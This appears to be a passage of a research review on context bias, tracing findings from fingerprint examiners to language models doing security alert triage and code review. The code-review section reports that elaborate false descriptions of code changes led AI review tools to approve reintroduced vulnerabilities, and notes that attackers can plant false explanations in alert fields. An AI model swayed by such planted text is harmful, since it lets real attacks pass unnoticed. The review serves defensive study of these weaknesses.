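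*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) uses probability to distinguish task-relevant context from irrelevant context. When an examiner is deciding whether a suspect left a print, context is task-relevant if it changes how probable the print's features are if the suspect left it, or if someone else did. The likelihood ratio compares these two probabilities. For example, knowing that a print came from a curved surface is relevant because the curve could explain a distortion. A confession changes only the prior odds that the suspect left the print, so it is irrelevant to the comparison.

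A confession can still be good evidence of guilt, but other people in the case will take it into account anyway. Suppose the print should have a likelihood ratio of 100 and the confession 10, and the two are independent. A court that hears both should multiply the odds of guilt by 1,000. If the confession has led the examiner to report the print's ratio as 1,000, the court will count the confession twice and multiply the odds by 10,000.

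The Commission also treated a suspect's criminal record, DNA results, and another examiner's match on a different object as irrelevant to comparing prints. The same facts can be relevant at other stages, such as deciding what to collect at a crime scene or explaining what the findings mean together.

Triage combines tasks that the Commission would separate. To establish what a log record shows, an analyst may need to know that the server's clock runs an hour slow, but not that the outside address is on a threat list. Deciding whether the alert is an attack also requires the threat-list entry. The same analyst or model usually does both tasks, so a SOC that applied the fingerprint rule to all of triage would discard useful evidence.

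Forensic specialists disagree about what information is relevant to their work. CSAFE's *What do Forensic Analysts Consider Relevant to their Decision Making* (2019) describes a survey of 183 analysts from four disciplines, who rated 16 types of information as essential, irrelevant or worth reviewing if available. Analysts within a discipline agreed completely on only three of the 64 combinations of discipline and information type, and they gave directly contradictory opinions on 45. Most analysts outside crime-scene investigation did agree that personal information about a suspect or victim was irrelevant to their work.

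### Objections and replies

Some fingerprint examiners rejected the idea that context could bias their judgments. Dror told a National Academies committee that the head of the Fingerprint Society had called experts susceptible to it "immature" and suggested they work in Disneyland. Even Charlton, who ran a police fingerprint laboratory, had been certain that the first experiment would find no effect, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

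A more serious objection is that five experts are too few. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested fifty experts and only the same four had changed their decisions, roughly 10% would still have been susceptible. This assumes that the story caused all four changes. As a rough check, examiners in the second experiment changed 8% of their decisions without any story. At that rate, at least four of five experts would change their decisions by chance in only about 2 of every 10,000 experiments. Even at a rate of 25%, it would happen less than 2% of the time. Despite its size, the first experiment is therefore good evidence that a very strong story can change experts' decisions. The second experiment provides much weaker evidence that ordinary case information did so.

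The test could also be called artificial because the story was so strong. Few examiners are told that a print is from the most famous error in their field. Dror and colleagues accept that the context was strong, but argue that such influences do occur. Their experts also believed they were doing normal work. Sunde and Dror's participants knew they were in a study, and their reports could not send anyone to prison, so they may have behaved differently than in real cases.

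Other critics argue that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled how evidence leads to convictions. In his model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information makes examiners accept weaker similarity as a match.

That reply works best for narrow comparisons. Sunde says that starting a digital examination with too little context is "like walking into a library", and that examiners may have to decide case by case what is irrelevant. She also warns against assuming that methods from other forensic fields will work in digital forensics. Linear sequential unmasking, which reveals context in stages, needs more research in digital forensics, she says. She prefers that examiners write down competing hypotheses and record the evidence for each.

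The National Commission on Forensic Science suggested that a case manager could read the whole file and pass only the relevant parts to the examiner. The directors of US crime laboratories asked whether small laboratories could manage this, and another commenter pointed out that electronic file systems might reveal the rest of the case anyway. The Commission replied that case managers were only one option, and that laboratories should change any file system that makes it hard to withhold irrelevant parts of the file.

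### Bias among security analysts

There is much less direct evidence about security analysts. No controlled experiment on confirmation bias in SOC staff appears to have been published by late 2026. *Cry Wolf* (2020) introduced a platform for testing how analysts judge simulated alarms. The platform's designers planned to use it that summer to study anchoring, but no results seem to have appeared.

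In the field exercise with 12 SOC analysts, Moosmann and colleagues found that the analysts made the correct decision in 83% of their answers but gave a correct explanation in only 39%. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the alarms correctly. The exercise could not show whether context biased the analysts, because the researchers did not vary it, but the results suggest that a SOC cannot reliably detect bias by asking analysts why they reached a verdict.

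There is also some evidence of confirmation bias in the related profession of government threat assessment. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested most of the national risk analysts in one European country. Training reduced the analysts' confirmation bias, so they had some before the training.

### What carries over to a language model

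The human experiments identify kinds of context worth testing on a model, such as a confident earlier verdict, a single suspect or a reassuring fact about a person. Their results cannot be used to predict how large the effects on a model will be. A model has no career to protect, and it does not get tired or find a crime upsetting. But people with careers and loyalties write the tickets it reads, so their motives can still influence its conclusions.

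Models are much easier to test than people. Dror and colleagues needed experts who had agreed to a secret test, whose old cases were available and who had never seen Mayfield's print. A tester can run the same log record through a model hundreds of times in fresh sessions. The tester can also withhold a fact from the model completely, whereas an examiner who has heard about a confession cannot forget it.

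The disagreement that Sunde and Dror measured among examiners is a weakness, but it also means that a second examiner may notice what the first one missed. If a SOC uses one model for every alert, a misleading sentence in a playbook can bias thousands of verdicts in the same direction. At the Illinois centre's lowest volume of 24,000 alerts a day, an error that affected one alert in a thousand would produce 24 wrong verdicts daily, and a second run of the same model with the same playbook would probably repeat most of them.

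## How surrounding text shifts language models' judgments in general tests

Most experiments on surrounding text use everyday questions rather than security logs, but they work like the paired-context test. The added text usually gives the model little or no reason to change its answer.

### Stories about other workplaces

In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight language models 24 everyday decisions at work, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. In one, an arts centre has 80 sets of greeting cards to make and a new way to fold them. The model must choose between trying the method on ten sets first and using it on all 80, and neither choice is right or wrong.

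In some runs, the model first read an invented report of about 300 words on events elsewhere. For the greeting-card task, this was an insurer's digest about new procedures at factories, repair depots and farm processors. In one version the procedures worked at first and later failed, and in the other they kept working. Both included a warning that the records came from many unrelated processes, and the model had no instructions to use them. Nearly every model answered each version of each task 120 times, with varied option order and question format. The table shows how often the models chose the less cautious option.

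| Model | No report | Report of failures | Report of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 40% | 40% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 45% | 40% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48% | 17% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 1% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43% | 7% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 1% | 83% |
| Average | 43% | 19% | 69% |

On average, reports of failures lowered the share of less cautious choices by about 25 percentage points, and reports of successes raised it by about the same amount. The largest shift was nearly 50 points, in GPT-5.6 Sol. The three commercial models shifted more on average than the five open-weight ones (models that anyone can download and run), so the more capable models were not more stable. However, the researchers had switched off the commercial models' reasoning and accepted only a choice between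 the two options.

Reasoning may not have helped. When Zheng and colleagues turned it on for Qwen3-32B, the effect of success reports grew from 31 to 55 points. They read a non-random sample of 48 of its reasoning traces. All 48 used the report to support a choice, 25 of them after describing it as limited evidence. One contained the false assumption that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the organisations in the report.

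It is hard to say how much of this shift is bias. If new procedures often fail late in other workplaces, that is weak evidence about a new way to fold cards, and even a small, reasonable change of belief could tip a close decision the same way every time.

### Reviews that should not matter

Zheng and colleagues removed this doubt with 24 shopping tasks that each had a correct answer. The five open-weight models had to pick the cheapest product that met every listed requirement. In one task, a shopper needs a charger of at least 65 watts. The correct choice is the 65-watt charger for A$49, because the A$44 charger supplies only 60 watts. The added reviews discussed things that were not requirements, such as packaging, labels and the politeness of customer service.

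Without reviews, the models gave the wrong product an average probability of 9%. This rose to 20% when the reviews criticised the right product or praised the wrong one, so the odds of a wrong answer rose by a factor of about 2.5. The reviews had a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should not have changed the odds.

Which product the reviews discussed mattered more than whether they were favourable. Praise for the wrong product raised its probability by 19 points, and criticism raised it by 17. The effect of praise ranged from under 4 points in one model to nearly 30 in another. If triage works the same way, a ticket that mentions data theft only to rule it out could still raise the probability a model assigns to data theft.

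The same five models also judged nine false claims about wind power after reading passages about other subjects. Their average acceptance of the false claims rose from 14% to 28%, while acceptance of nine true statements stayed at about 89%. The passages could still suggest an analogy to the claims. For example, before judging a claim that turbine gearboxes need new oil every 500 hours, the models read about a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent oil changes.

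### Tool responses and warning prompts

An agent usually receives outside documents as tool responses, which the system marks as separate from the user's request. To test whether this separation protects a model, Zheng and colleagues put the workplace reports in a tool response. Four of the five open-weight models still became more cautious after failures and less cautious after successes. The fifth, Mistral, became less cautious after both.

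Putting the report in a tool response weakened some of the effects. Qwen3-30B-A3B's shift towards caution fell from 42 points to 10, but another model's rose from 18 to 22. This was an exploratory test with one question format. It changed both the report's position and its label, so either could explain the differences.

Warning prompts had mixed results too. Adding the sentence "When using external information, evaluate it critically" reduced the average effect of failure reports in the open-weight models from 14 points to 9, but the effect of success reports rose from about 22 points to 23.

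Part of the apparent improvement came from the warning making models more cautious in general. It cut their less cautious choices from 43% to 34% when they had no report to evaluate, but only from 29% to 25% when they had a failure report, which narrowed the gap between the two conditions. This reduction in the gap was also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.067 after correction for multiple tests. In triage, a warning like this could appear to reduce bias while producing more needless escalations.

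A different reminder asked the models to be objective when the added text was real Reddit opinions about housing, energy and office work. Replacing one housing opinion with its opposite moved the models' choices by 56 points without the reminder and 47 with it. Across the three topics, the reminder reduced the effect by 15% to 20%. Zheng and colleagues did not test either reminder on the commercial models.

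### Biased retrieval and biased reading

The researchers chose the added text in these experiments, but in a RAG system, information about the user or the task can also influence which passages the search finds. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from bias in how the model reads the passages, using 12 language models and 3,575 financial filings by large American companies.

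Each model gave a filing two scores from −1 (a poor outlook) to +1 (a good one). The first was a neutral reading of the evidence, and the prompt said that it must not depend on the user. The second could reflect the user's preferences. Asaad and colleagues then tested how far roles such as "short seller", an investor who profits when a share price falls, moved the neutral score. They compared three conditions:

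- The role appeared in both the search query and the prompt, so each role could receive different passages.
- A neutral search supplied the same eight passages to every role.
- The passages stayed the same and the model acted as a neutral analyst, but the prompt described a user with similar preferences.

In the first condition, where the role influenced the search, four of the main roles moved the neutral score by 0.20 on average. With identical passages, 69% of that effect remained (44% to 89% for individual models), so most of the bias came from how the models read the evidence. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored filings 0.47 lower as a short seller than as a neutral analyst when its role influenced the search, and 0.43 lower when both roles read the same passages.

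Retrieval bias may not always be this small. Passages for different roles overlapped by about two-thirds, so the search could add little bias. Retrieval could matter more in a SOC, where one search might return tickets about backups and another might return reports about data theft. It also mattered in some individual filings. When DeepSeek-V3.1 played a short seller and that role shaped the search, it emphasised the risks in a 2021 filing by the chip maker AMD. With the neutral passages, it emphasised a 93% rise in revenue and gave a score half a point higher.

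Describing the user's preferences instead of assigning the model a role reduced bias more than fixing the search did. For the short seller, it removed 51% to 87% of the remaining bias, depending on the model. One explanation is that the role worked as an instruction, since it included looking for accounting problems and hidden liabilities. A SOC prompt that begins "You are a threat hunter" may have a similar effect. Asaad and colleagues had no independent correct score for each filing, so they measured how unstable the readings were, not how wrong they were.

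### Anchoring on early information

Anchoring occurs when an early value or verdict pulls later judgments toward it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a number from a wheel of fortune, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after the number 10 and 45% after the number 65.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, asked six language models similar questions. He measured the probability that each model gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and used these to calculate the average answer. Changing the number from 10 to 65 typically raised this average by about 7 points, compared with 20 in the human experiment. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a single question. The models were small and old, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2. With some prompts, the higher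 number lowered the average.

The first information in a real case is usually relevant, unlike a number from a wheel. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this harder problem in emergency medicine in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. A triage nurse first asks why the patient has come, then collects vital signs and medical history, and finally assigns an urgency level from 1 to 5. Six models assigned these levels for 425 simulated conversations and 50 written by clinicians, giving a new answer at five points in each conversation.

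The researchers scored the models' agreement with the correct levels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Models given the complete patient record at once scored between 0.59 and 0.70. All of them did worse with the conversations, and seeing more of the conversation helped little or not at all. Deleting the opening exchange about the patient's complaint changed scores by up to 0.21, and the change persisted as the conversation continued. Deleting later exchanges made almost no difference.

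The later exchanges contained useful evidence. In a separate test on 50 conversations, models and three expert clinicians could wait before choosing a level. The clinicians usually waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295. The models could extract relevant facts from the later exchanges, but as four of them read further, the probability they gave to the correct level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value.

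The order of the information does not fully explain these results. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, the models' scores returned to normal once the models had read it. The models apparently gave the complaint too much weight wherever it appeared, although shuffling the whole conversation also changed their scores. Some extra weight is reasonable because the first steps of the urgency scale depend heavily on the complaint. The problem was that evidence the clinicians found useful barely improved the models' answers.

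An alert's title is similar to the patient's complaint. It comes first and often names a suspected problem, such as "possible data theft", before anyone has investigated. If the clinical result carries over, an agent could collect the right logs and still not change its first judgment. Voting among several models might not correct this, because the models in the clinical tests agreed with one another more than with the correct levels.

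### When irrelevant text has little effect

Some models handled irrelevant context well. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested how well 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, judged whether requests to a chatbot were safe. One set contained 194 requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024. The models judged each request with no explanation, with a correct explanation of the unfamiliar term, or with an explanation for a different request.

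Correct explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Mismatched explanations caused no notable drop. This is the result we would want from a model that can tell useful context from useless.

This stability came partly from a general tendency to keep the same verdict. When Alloula and colleagues gave the judges new safety policies that should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on another set of requests, only about 5% changed. A SOC model with the same tendency might ignore a new playbook as well as an irrelevant ticket.

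Distracting text often does more harm when it is about the same subject as the question. Kim and colleagues found this with irrelevant passages, and newer work supports it. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing dissimilar distracting text with similar text cut accuracy from 88% to 80% on mathematics problems and from 52% to 21% on analogies, but did not reduce it on a third task. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reasoning models, which also reasoned for longer as the distracting text became more like the question.

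The pronoun experiment by Kumar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A sentence that used "her" for a customer made models more likely to choose "she" for a mechanic in the next sentence. In all five models except Llama, related sentences like this one changed the answers more than unrelated ones did. However, only the related sentences contained a pronoun, so their topic may not explain the whole difference.

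Similar formatting can distract models more than similar names. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test that kept the amount of added text constant. Every model lost the most accuracy when the added text consisted of records in the same format about different entities. Records about entities with similar names did little harm to the two strongest models. Security logs and asset inventories consist largely of records that repeat the same fields for thousands of machines.

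However, even text on a distant topic can affect a model's judgment. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant sentences lowered the score a model gave to the correct answer, whether they were about physics, another country or a different fact about the same country.

### What could reconcile the results

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2025) placed an irrelevant sentence before simple factual questions. Llama 3's accuracy fell only from 47% to 43%, but 38% of its answers changed. Mistral's accuracy fell by three percentage points, while 48% of its answers changed. Many of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

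In the safety tests too, verdicts can change while the average stays stable. On a second set of 779 multilingual items, the judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts when they received extra context. Almost 30% could still have changed, and some of those changes could cancel out in an overall score. A SOC that checks only accuracy could miss similar changes.

The effect of added text also depends on how strongly the model already favours an answer. Suppose a passage multiplies the odds of an answer by 4. An answer that starts at 50% rises to 80%, but one that starts at 1% rises only to about 4%. The workplace decisions started near 50% on average, so added text could easily change them. Models judging familiar safety questions often strongly favour one verdict already. Consistent with this, Alloula and colleagues found about twice as many changed verdicts on the set with new slang and events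 as on the multilingual set. Verdicts also changed more often when a request contained rarer words.

The added text may also need to contain something the model can use as an answer. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a model correctly says that a film's original language was French, but after a sentence about the Honda Civic, it says Japanese. It appears to combine the type of answer the question requires, a language, with a fact from the added sentence, Honda's home country. The researchers examined 500 new candidate answers that appeared after irrelevant sentences, and 71% fitted this pattern. A misplaced definition of slang contains no such answer to whether a request is safe, which may be why the judges could ignore it.

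These explanations fit the results, but no experiment has tested them together. A single correction probably wouldn't remove the effect either. In the pronoun experiment, between 19% and 52% of the sentence pairs depended on context in a way that neither a general preference nor simple copying could explain.

### Why security knowledge bases are a difficult case

A security knowledge base tends to supply the kind of text that shifted models' judgments in these tests, because its search favours passages that resemble the alert. Old tickets usually end with a verdict, which the model can reuse as its answer. The model may also lack a strong prior expectation of what is normal for a particular company's servers.

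For the backup-server alert, a search might return five old tickets about large night-time transfers on other servers, all closed as scheduled backups. They contain little information about this transfer, but a filter that removed off-topic passages would keep all five.

Ignoring the tickets completely would also be a mistake. If they are a fair sample of past alerts, they provide some evidence about the base rate. The model should use them only to estimate that rate, since the five explanations are about other transfers. The shopping reviews are a simpler test because the model should ignore them.

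### Limits for log analysis

None of these experiments used security logs, so their effect sizes cannot predict how often a triage model will be wrong. The workplace decisions contained very little evidence for either option, whereas a log can contain strong evidence, such as a command that deletes backups, which might outweigh a misleading ticket.

Most of the tests also supplied the added text in a single prompt and asked for an immediate answer, whereas an agent in a SOC may read dozens of search results and could look up the backup schedule before deciding. Further searches might correct an early mistake or collect more material that supports it. The models have also changed. The newest ones in the workplace experiment date from July 2026, and several other experiments used much older or smaller models.

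A shift towards caution adds a little time to the greeting-card task, but in SOC triage it could lead the model to catch an attack or to make hundreds of needless escalations, depending on which alerts it affects.

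## Experiments that reword a security task or question

The wording of a security task can affect a model's verdict even without an added document. Most experiments on this use program code, because public databases contain thousands of files with a known vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) alongside the patched versions. A model should flag the vulnerable file but not the patched one.

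### Telling the model that code is safe

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, sampled 250 such pairs from open-source projects. Some had injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands or scripts into a program's input. Others had memory flaws, where a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. Six models judged each file after one of five opening sentences:

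- a neutral request to look for vulnerabilities
- a weak warning that there might be a security issue
- a strong warning that the code had a named type of vulnerability
- a weak reassurance that the user believed the code was secure
- a strong reassurance that the code "has been reviewed and is free of" a named type of vulnerability

The strong reassurance had by far the largest effect. The table shows the share of files that each model flagged.

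| Model | Vulnerable: neutral | Vulnerable: reassured | Patched: neutral | Patched: reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

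Detection fell by 16 to 94 percentage points in the four models in the original March 2026 version of the study. In the two newer Claude models, it fell by 22 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 points for Opus 4.5, though the drop for Opus 4.5 could be due to chance.

After the reassurance, false negatives rose and false positives fell. GPT-4o-mini had previously flagged nearly every file, patched or not, so its 97% detection rate did not show that it could tell vulnerable files from patched ones. The reassurance mostly changed its default answer from "vulnerable" to "safe".

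The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate grew in all six models. For Sonnet 4.5 it went from about 2 points to 21, because false positives fell much more than detection did. The reassurance named a type of flaw, which may have widened the gap by stopping the model from flagging unrelated problems. The sentence therefore contained a useful hint as well as a claim that was false for half of the files.

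The models also found fewer of the flaws than their detection rates suggest. When Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the explanations by hand, between 46% and 71% of the neutral detections, depending on the model, pointed to the wrong problem. However, in a sample of 240 false positives on patched files, a quarter identified a real flaw other than the one under study.

The weak reassurance cut detection by 54 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23 in GPT-4o-mini, but by less than 2 in the other four models. Warnings about a flaw rarely raised false positives, but this may not mean the models resist alarming suggestions, because five of the six already flagged at least 88% of patched files and had little room to flag more. Haiku had more room, and the strong warning raised its false positives by 14 points. The weak warning lowered them by 25, for no obvious reason.

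### Asking for compliance or for violations

A prompt can also bias a model without making a claim about the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations" of them. On 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ code, the second wording raised detection by an average of 20 points and false positives by 18.

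These are arguably different tasks, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge. Another pair of prompts kept the task the same, but one mentioned the delays that false alarms cause and the other mentioned the damage from missing a vulnerability. Detection was 25 points lower with the false-alarm prompt than with the damage prompt, which left detection close to its neutral level. A playbook that mentions alert fatigue might have a similar effect on a triage model.

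Across all of Shahriar and colleagues' tests, detection and false positives rose and fell almost one for one. They compare this to a volume knob that makes a model more or less willing to flag code without making it better at finding flaws. For GPT-5.2, asking for violations raised detection by 11 percentage points and false positives by 14. In a SOC with the Illinois centre's rate of ten attack alerts in every 100,000, the same shifts would mean about one more attack caught and nearly 14,000 more false alarms.

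Including an earlier verdict in the prompt had a similar effect on most models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for vulnerable code was 28 percentage points higher when the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" rather than "SAFE", but its false positive rate was also 32 points higher. GPT-5.2's detection rate was 9 points lower with the "VULNERABLE" label.

Shahriar and colleagues call this bias because a closer look at harmless code should not produce more false alarms. That argument isn't decisive, because if the earlier analysis is usually right, any file it marks is more likely to have a flaw. A reviewer who can't tell from the code might then reasonably flag more files, both flawed and harmless.

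Flaws that the model invents are better evidence of bias. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 flagged vulnerable code only when the prompt said that a senior security engineer had written it. It fully identified the actual flaw in only two of these cases, and its explanation was clearly wrong in five.

The type of flaw also mattered, but the studies divide flaws differently. In the March version of their study, Alexopoulos and colleagues described injection flaws as more susceptible to framing than memory flaws, yet 23 of the 34 cases that every model missed were memory flaws. Shahriar and colleagues separated flaws with a recognisable pattern from those that require following a program's logic, such as a possible division by zero. An earlier verdict shifted detection by an average of 17 points for the second kind and 10 for the first. The sentence about false alarms affected both about equally.

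### When the model can check the claim

A general statement such as "this code is safe" gives a model little to check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested more specific claims, written like the output of a code analysis program. For example, a false assurance might be that the code checks a number before using it, with the line cited, and a false alarm might be that an existing check is missing. Reading the code was enough to expose either error.

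The model deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances about them. False alarms, which were meant to mislead the model, instead raised its share of correct verdicts on 67 patched functions from 67% to 79%. They seem to have directed the model to the right line, where it found the supposedly missing check.

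Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models with reasoning switched off. On average, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by 16 points more than false alarms did. If the added text changed only the models' general willingness to flag, the shifts would be equal in both directions, so willingness to flag doesn't explain everything. However, the false assurances replaced true warnings about missing checks, so some of the lost detections may come from losing a useful warning rather than from believing a false statement.

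If triage models behave the same way, a model may investigate a transfer described as "possible data theft" and find it innocent, but stop investigating one described as an "approved backup."

### Misleading descriptions of code changes

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two commercial review tools on changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities into real projects. Simple claims that a change was safe had almost no effect and sometimes made the tools more likely to flag the change. More elaborate false descriptions led the tools to approve nearly every change.

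Deleting the main description restored detection in 16 of the 32 approved cases. Also deleting the commit messages and code comments restored it in 12 more. The tools had approved the last four even with a plain description, so the misleading text did not cause those misses. In the March version of the study, removing the descriptions and telling the model to judge only the code recovered nearly all missed detections. Instructions alone may be less dependable, since those Liu and Gao tried did not reliably stop models from relying on false notes.

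Descriptions of code changes resemble the change tickets that a SOC attaches to alerts, and attackers can plant false explanations in some alert fields too. But the effect on triage could be larger or smaller than the effect on code review, because the tasks differ. A vulnerability is often visible in the code, so a careful reader can check a reassuring claim against it, whereas a log rarely shows whether anyone authorised a transfer. Also, about half of the files in these experiments were vulnerable, while almost all alerts in a SOC are harmless.

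### A leading question about a port scan

SIABench, a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, is closer to SOC work. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark's main part from 25 attack scenarios on websites that train junior analysts. The agent has to answer 229 questions about evidence that includes logs, recorded network traffic and copies of computer memory.

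A security professional on the team noticed that many of the original questions gave away part of the answer. The researchers rewrote them to ask first whether something had happened and then who did it. They also removed details such as the type of file involved and the number of attacker addresses.

One scenario involves a port scan, in which one machine tries many of another machine's ports (numbered connection points for services such as websites or email) to see which are open. The original question was "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" GPT-4o-mini generated a plan to extract the source addresses and queried its analysis tool for a summary of the traffic between machines. It wrongly named 10.251.96.5, the target of the scan, because that address appeared as the main source of traffic.

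The rewritten question began "Is there any evidence of port scanning in the network traffic?", followed by a request for the address responsible. This time the model first described a scan as one address trying to connect to various ports. It then counted the traffic for each combination of sender, receiver and destination port. It correctly named 10.251.96.4, which had sent traffic to several ports on the other machine.

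Jajodia and colleagues conclude that the neutral question improved the model's reasoning. The second test was better because it separated the ports, but the reasoning still had errors. The model planned to look for packets that open a connection, yet its command counted packets of every kind. It cited 6,365 "connections", mostly to port 80, as evidence of a scan. Websites normally use port 80, so heavy traffic to it is not by itself a sign of a port scan.

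### A neutral question that lost a clue

In another scenario, the neutral question produced the worse answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to search a copy of a computer's memory to answer the original question, "What is the full URL of the PHP file that the attacker visited?" PHP is a programming language for websites, and its files usually end in ".php". The model searched for that ending, found several web addresses and picked the correct one.

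The rewritten question was whether there was any evidence that the attacker had visited a web address pointing to a file, and if so, which one. The model again searched for web addresses, but kept only results that contained endings such as ".exe" (programs) and ".zip" (compressed archives), which excluded the PHP address. The results showed only ordinary system files, and the model stopped searching after trying a few other methods.

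Jajodia and colleagues attribute the failure to the broader, more open-ended task. The first search suggests a more specific problem. The neutral question removed the questioner's assumption but left "file" undefined, so the model made its own incorrect assumption that "file" meant something to download.

These are two selected examples, and Jajodia and colleagues don't report how the original and rewritten questions compare across the whole benchmark. When they ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three times on each task with identical settings, the results varied, and a single wrong command could change the final answer. Either example might therefore turn out differently if repeated.

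Fourteen security professionals and researchers rated how strongly they agreed that the rewritten questions were closer to real investigations. The average rating was between "agree" and "strongly agree", though people who had spent at least a year in a SOC gave slightly lower scores. These ratings suggest that the new questions are more realistic, but don't show that they lead to better answers.

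### Separating a hint from an assumption

The rewritten port-scan question no longer presupposed that a scan had taken place, but it still mentioned port scanning, so the model still had a clue about what pattern to look for. The original PHP question presupposed that the attacker had visited a file and gave the file's type. The rewrite removed both, leaving the model without the clue it needed.

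A third version could have kept the clue without the presupposition: "Is there evidence that the attacker visited a PHP page? If so, what is its full address?" SIABench did not test this wording, which would still direct the search towards one possibility. Jajodia and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains in their rewritten questions because the questions guide the investigation.

The people who wrote the original questions also already knew the answers, an advantage that an analyst lacks. All 25 scenarios contained real attacks, so accepting that an attack had happened rarely hurt a model's answers. In a SOC, where most alerts are harmless, a model that accepted this would often search for the culprit in an attack that never happened.

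Whether a hint belongs in the question depends on where it came from. If an analyst has seen a request for a PHP page in another log, the prompt should say so, preferably with the log entry included so that the model can check it. If the analyst is only guessing, the prompt should present PHP as one possibility among others.

In the backup-server case, an analyst could ask whether the 02:14 transfer matches a scheduled job and, if not, which people or programs could have used the service account. That wording keeps the time and account from the log and leaves the administrator's involvement as one of several possible explanations.

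## Tests of log analysis with added knowledge

Most of the experiments so far added text that was false or should have made no difference. People who build log-analysis tools instead pick knowledge that ought to help, give it to a model and measure the improvement. Their results are the best evidence for enrichment, and the gains are often large.

Most of these studies report precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks, and recall, the share of attacks that the model flags. False alarms lower precision, and missed attacks lower recall.

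### Explanations of past log lines

Peng, Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion*, built a system called EnrichLog that looks for abnormal lines in supercomputer logs. It works in four steps:

1. A language model condenses the documentation of a log collection, including its definition of "abnormal", into a short summary.
2. Software groups past log lines that differ only in details such as numbers, and picks normal and abnormal examples from each group.
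3. A model receives each example with its correct label and the summary, and writes a brief explanation of why the line is normal or abnormal.
4. For each new line, a search finds the most similar explanations and past lines and adds them to the prompt.

The table shows how Mistral-7B, a small open model, did on 2,000 log lines from one supercomputer, 8% of which were abnormal. RAGLog is an earlier method that retrieves similar past lines without explanations.

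| Added knowledge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 99% |
| Summary only | 22% | 82% |
| Similar past lines (RAGLog) | 92% | 100% |
| Past lines and explanations (EnrichLog) | 99% | 99% |

Without added knowledge, the model caught nearly every abnormal line but raised about 490 false alarms, compared with two when it used EnrichLog. Most of that improvement came from the similar past lines, and the summary alone made the model worse. The explanations mattered more on another supercomputer's logs, where precision was 16% with RAGLog and 93% with EnrichLog, and recall was perfect with both.

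Peng and colleagues also varied the documentation they gave the model that wrote the explanations. Mistral's precision was 97.5% when that model had no documentation, 99.4% when it had the summary and 87.2% when it had the full documents. Recall barely changed. Peng and colleagues attributed the lower precision with the full documents to technical detail that confused the small models they used.

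Another of their tests measured how confident models were in the correct label. Explanations raised this confidence more than past lines did, and the two together raised it most. But the test covered only lines that the model had originally got wrong, so it couldn't show whether the added knowledge turned any right answers wrong.

EnrichLog also works partly by looking up the answer, since a new line usually resembles a past line with a known label. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an entirely new kind of line may lead the system to retrieve irrelevant knowledge, and that similar lines can deserve different labels on different systems. The logs also mainly record machine faults, which aren't deliberately disguised as normal activity the way attacks can be.

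### An expert's method for reading web logs

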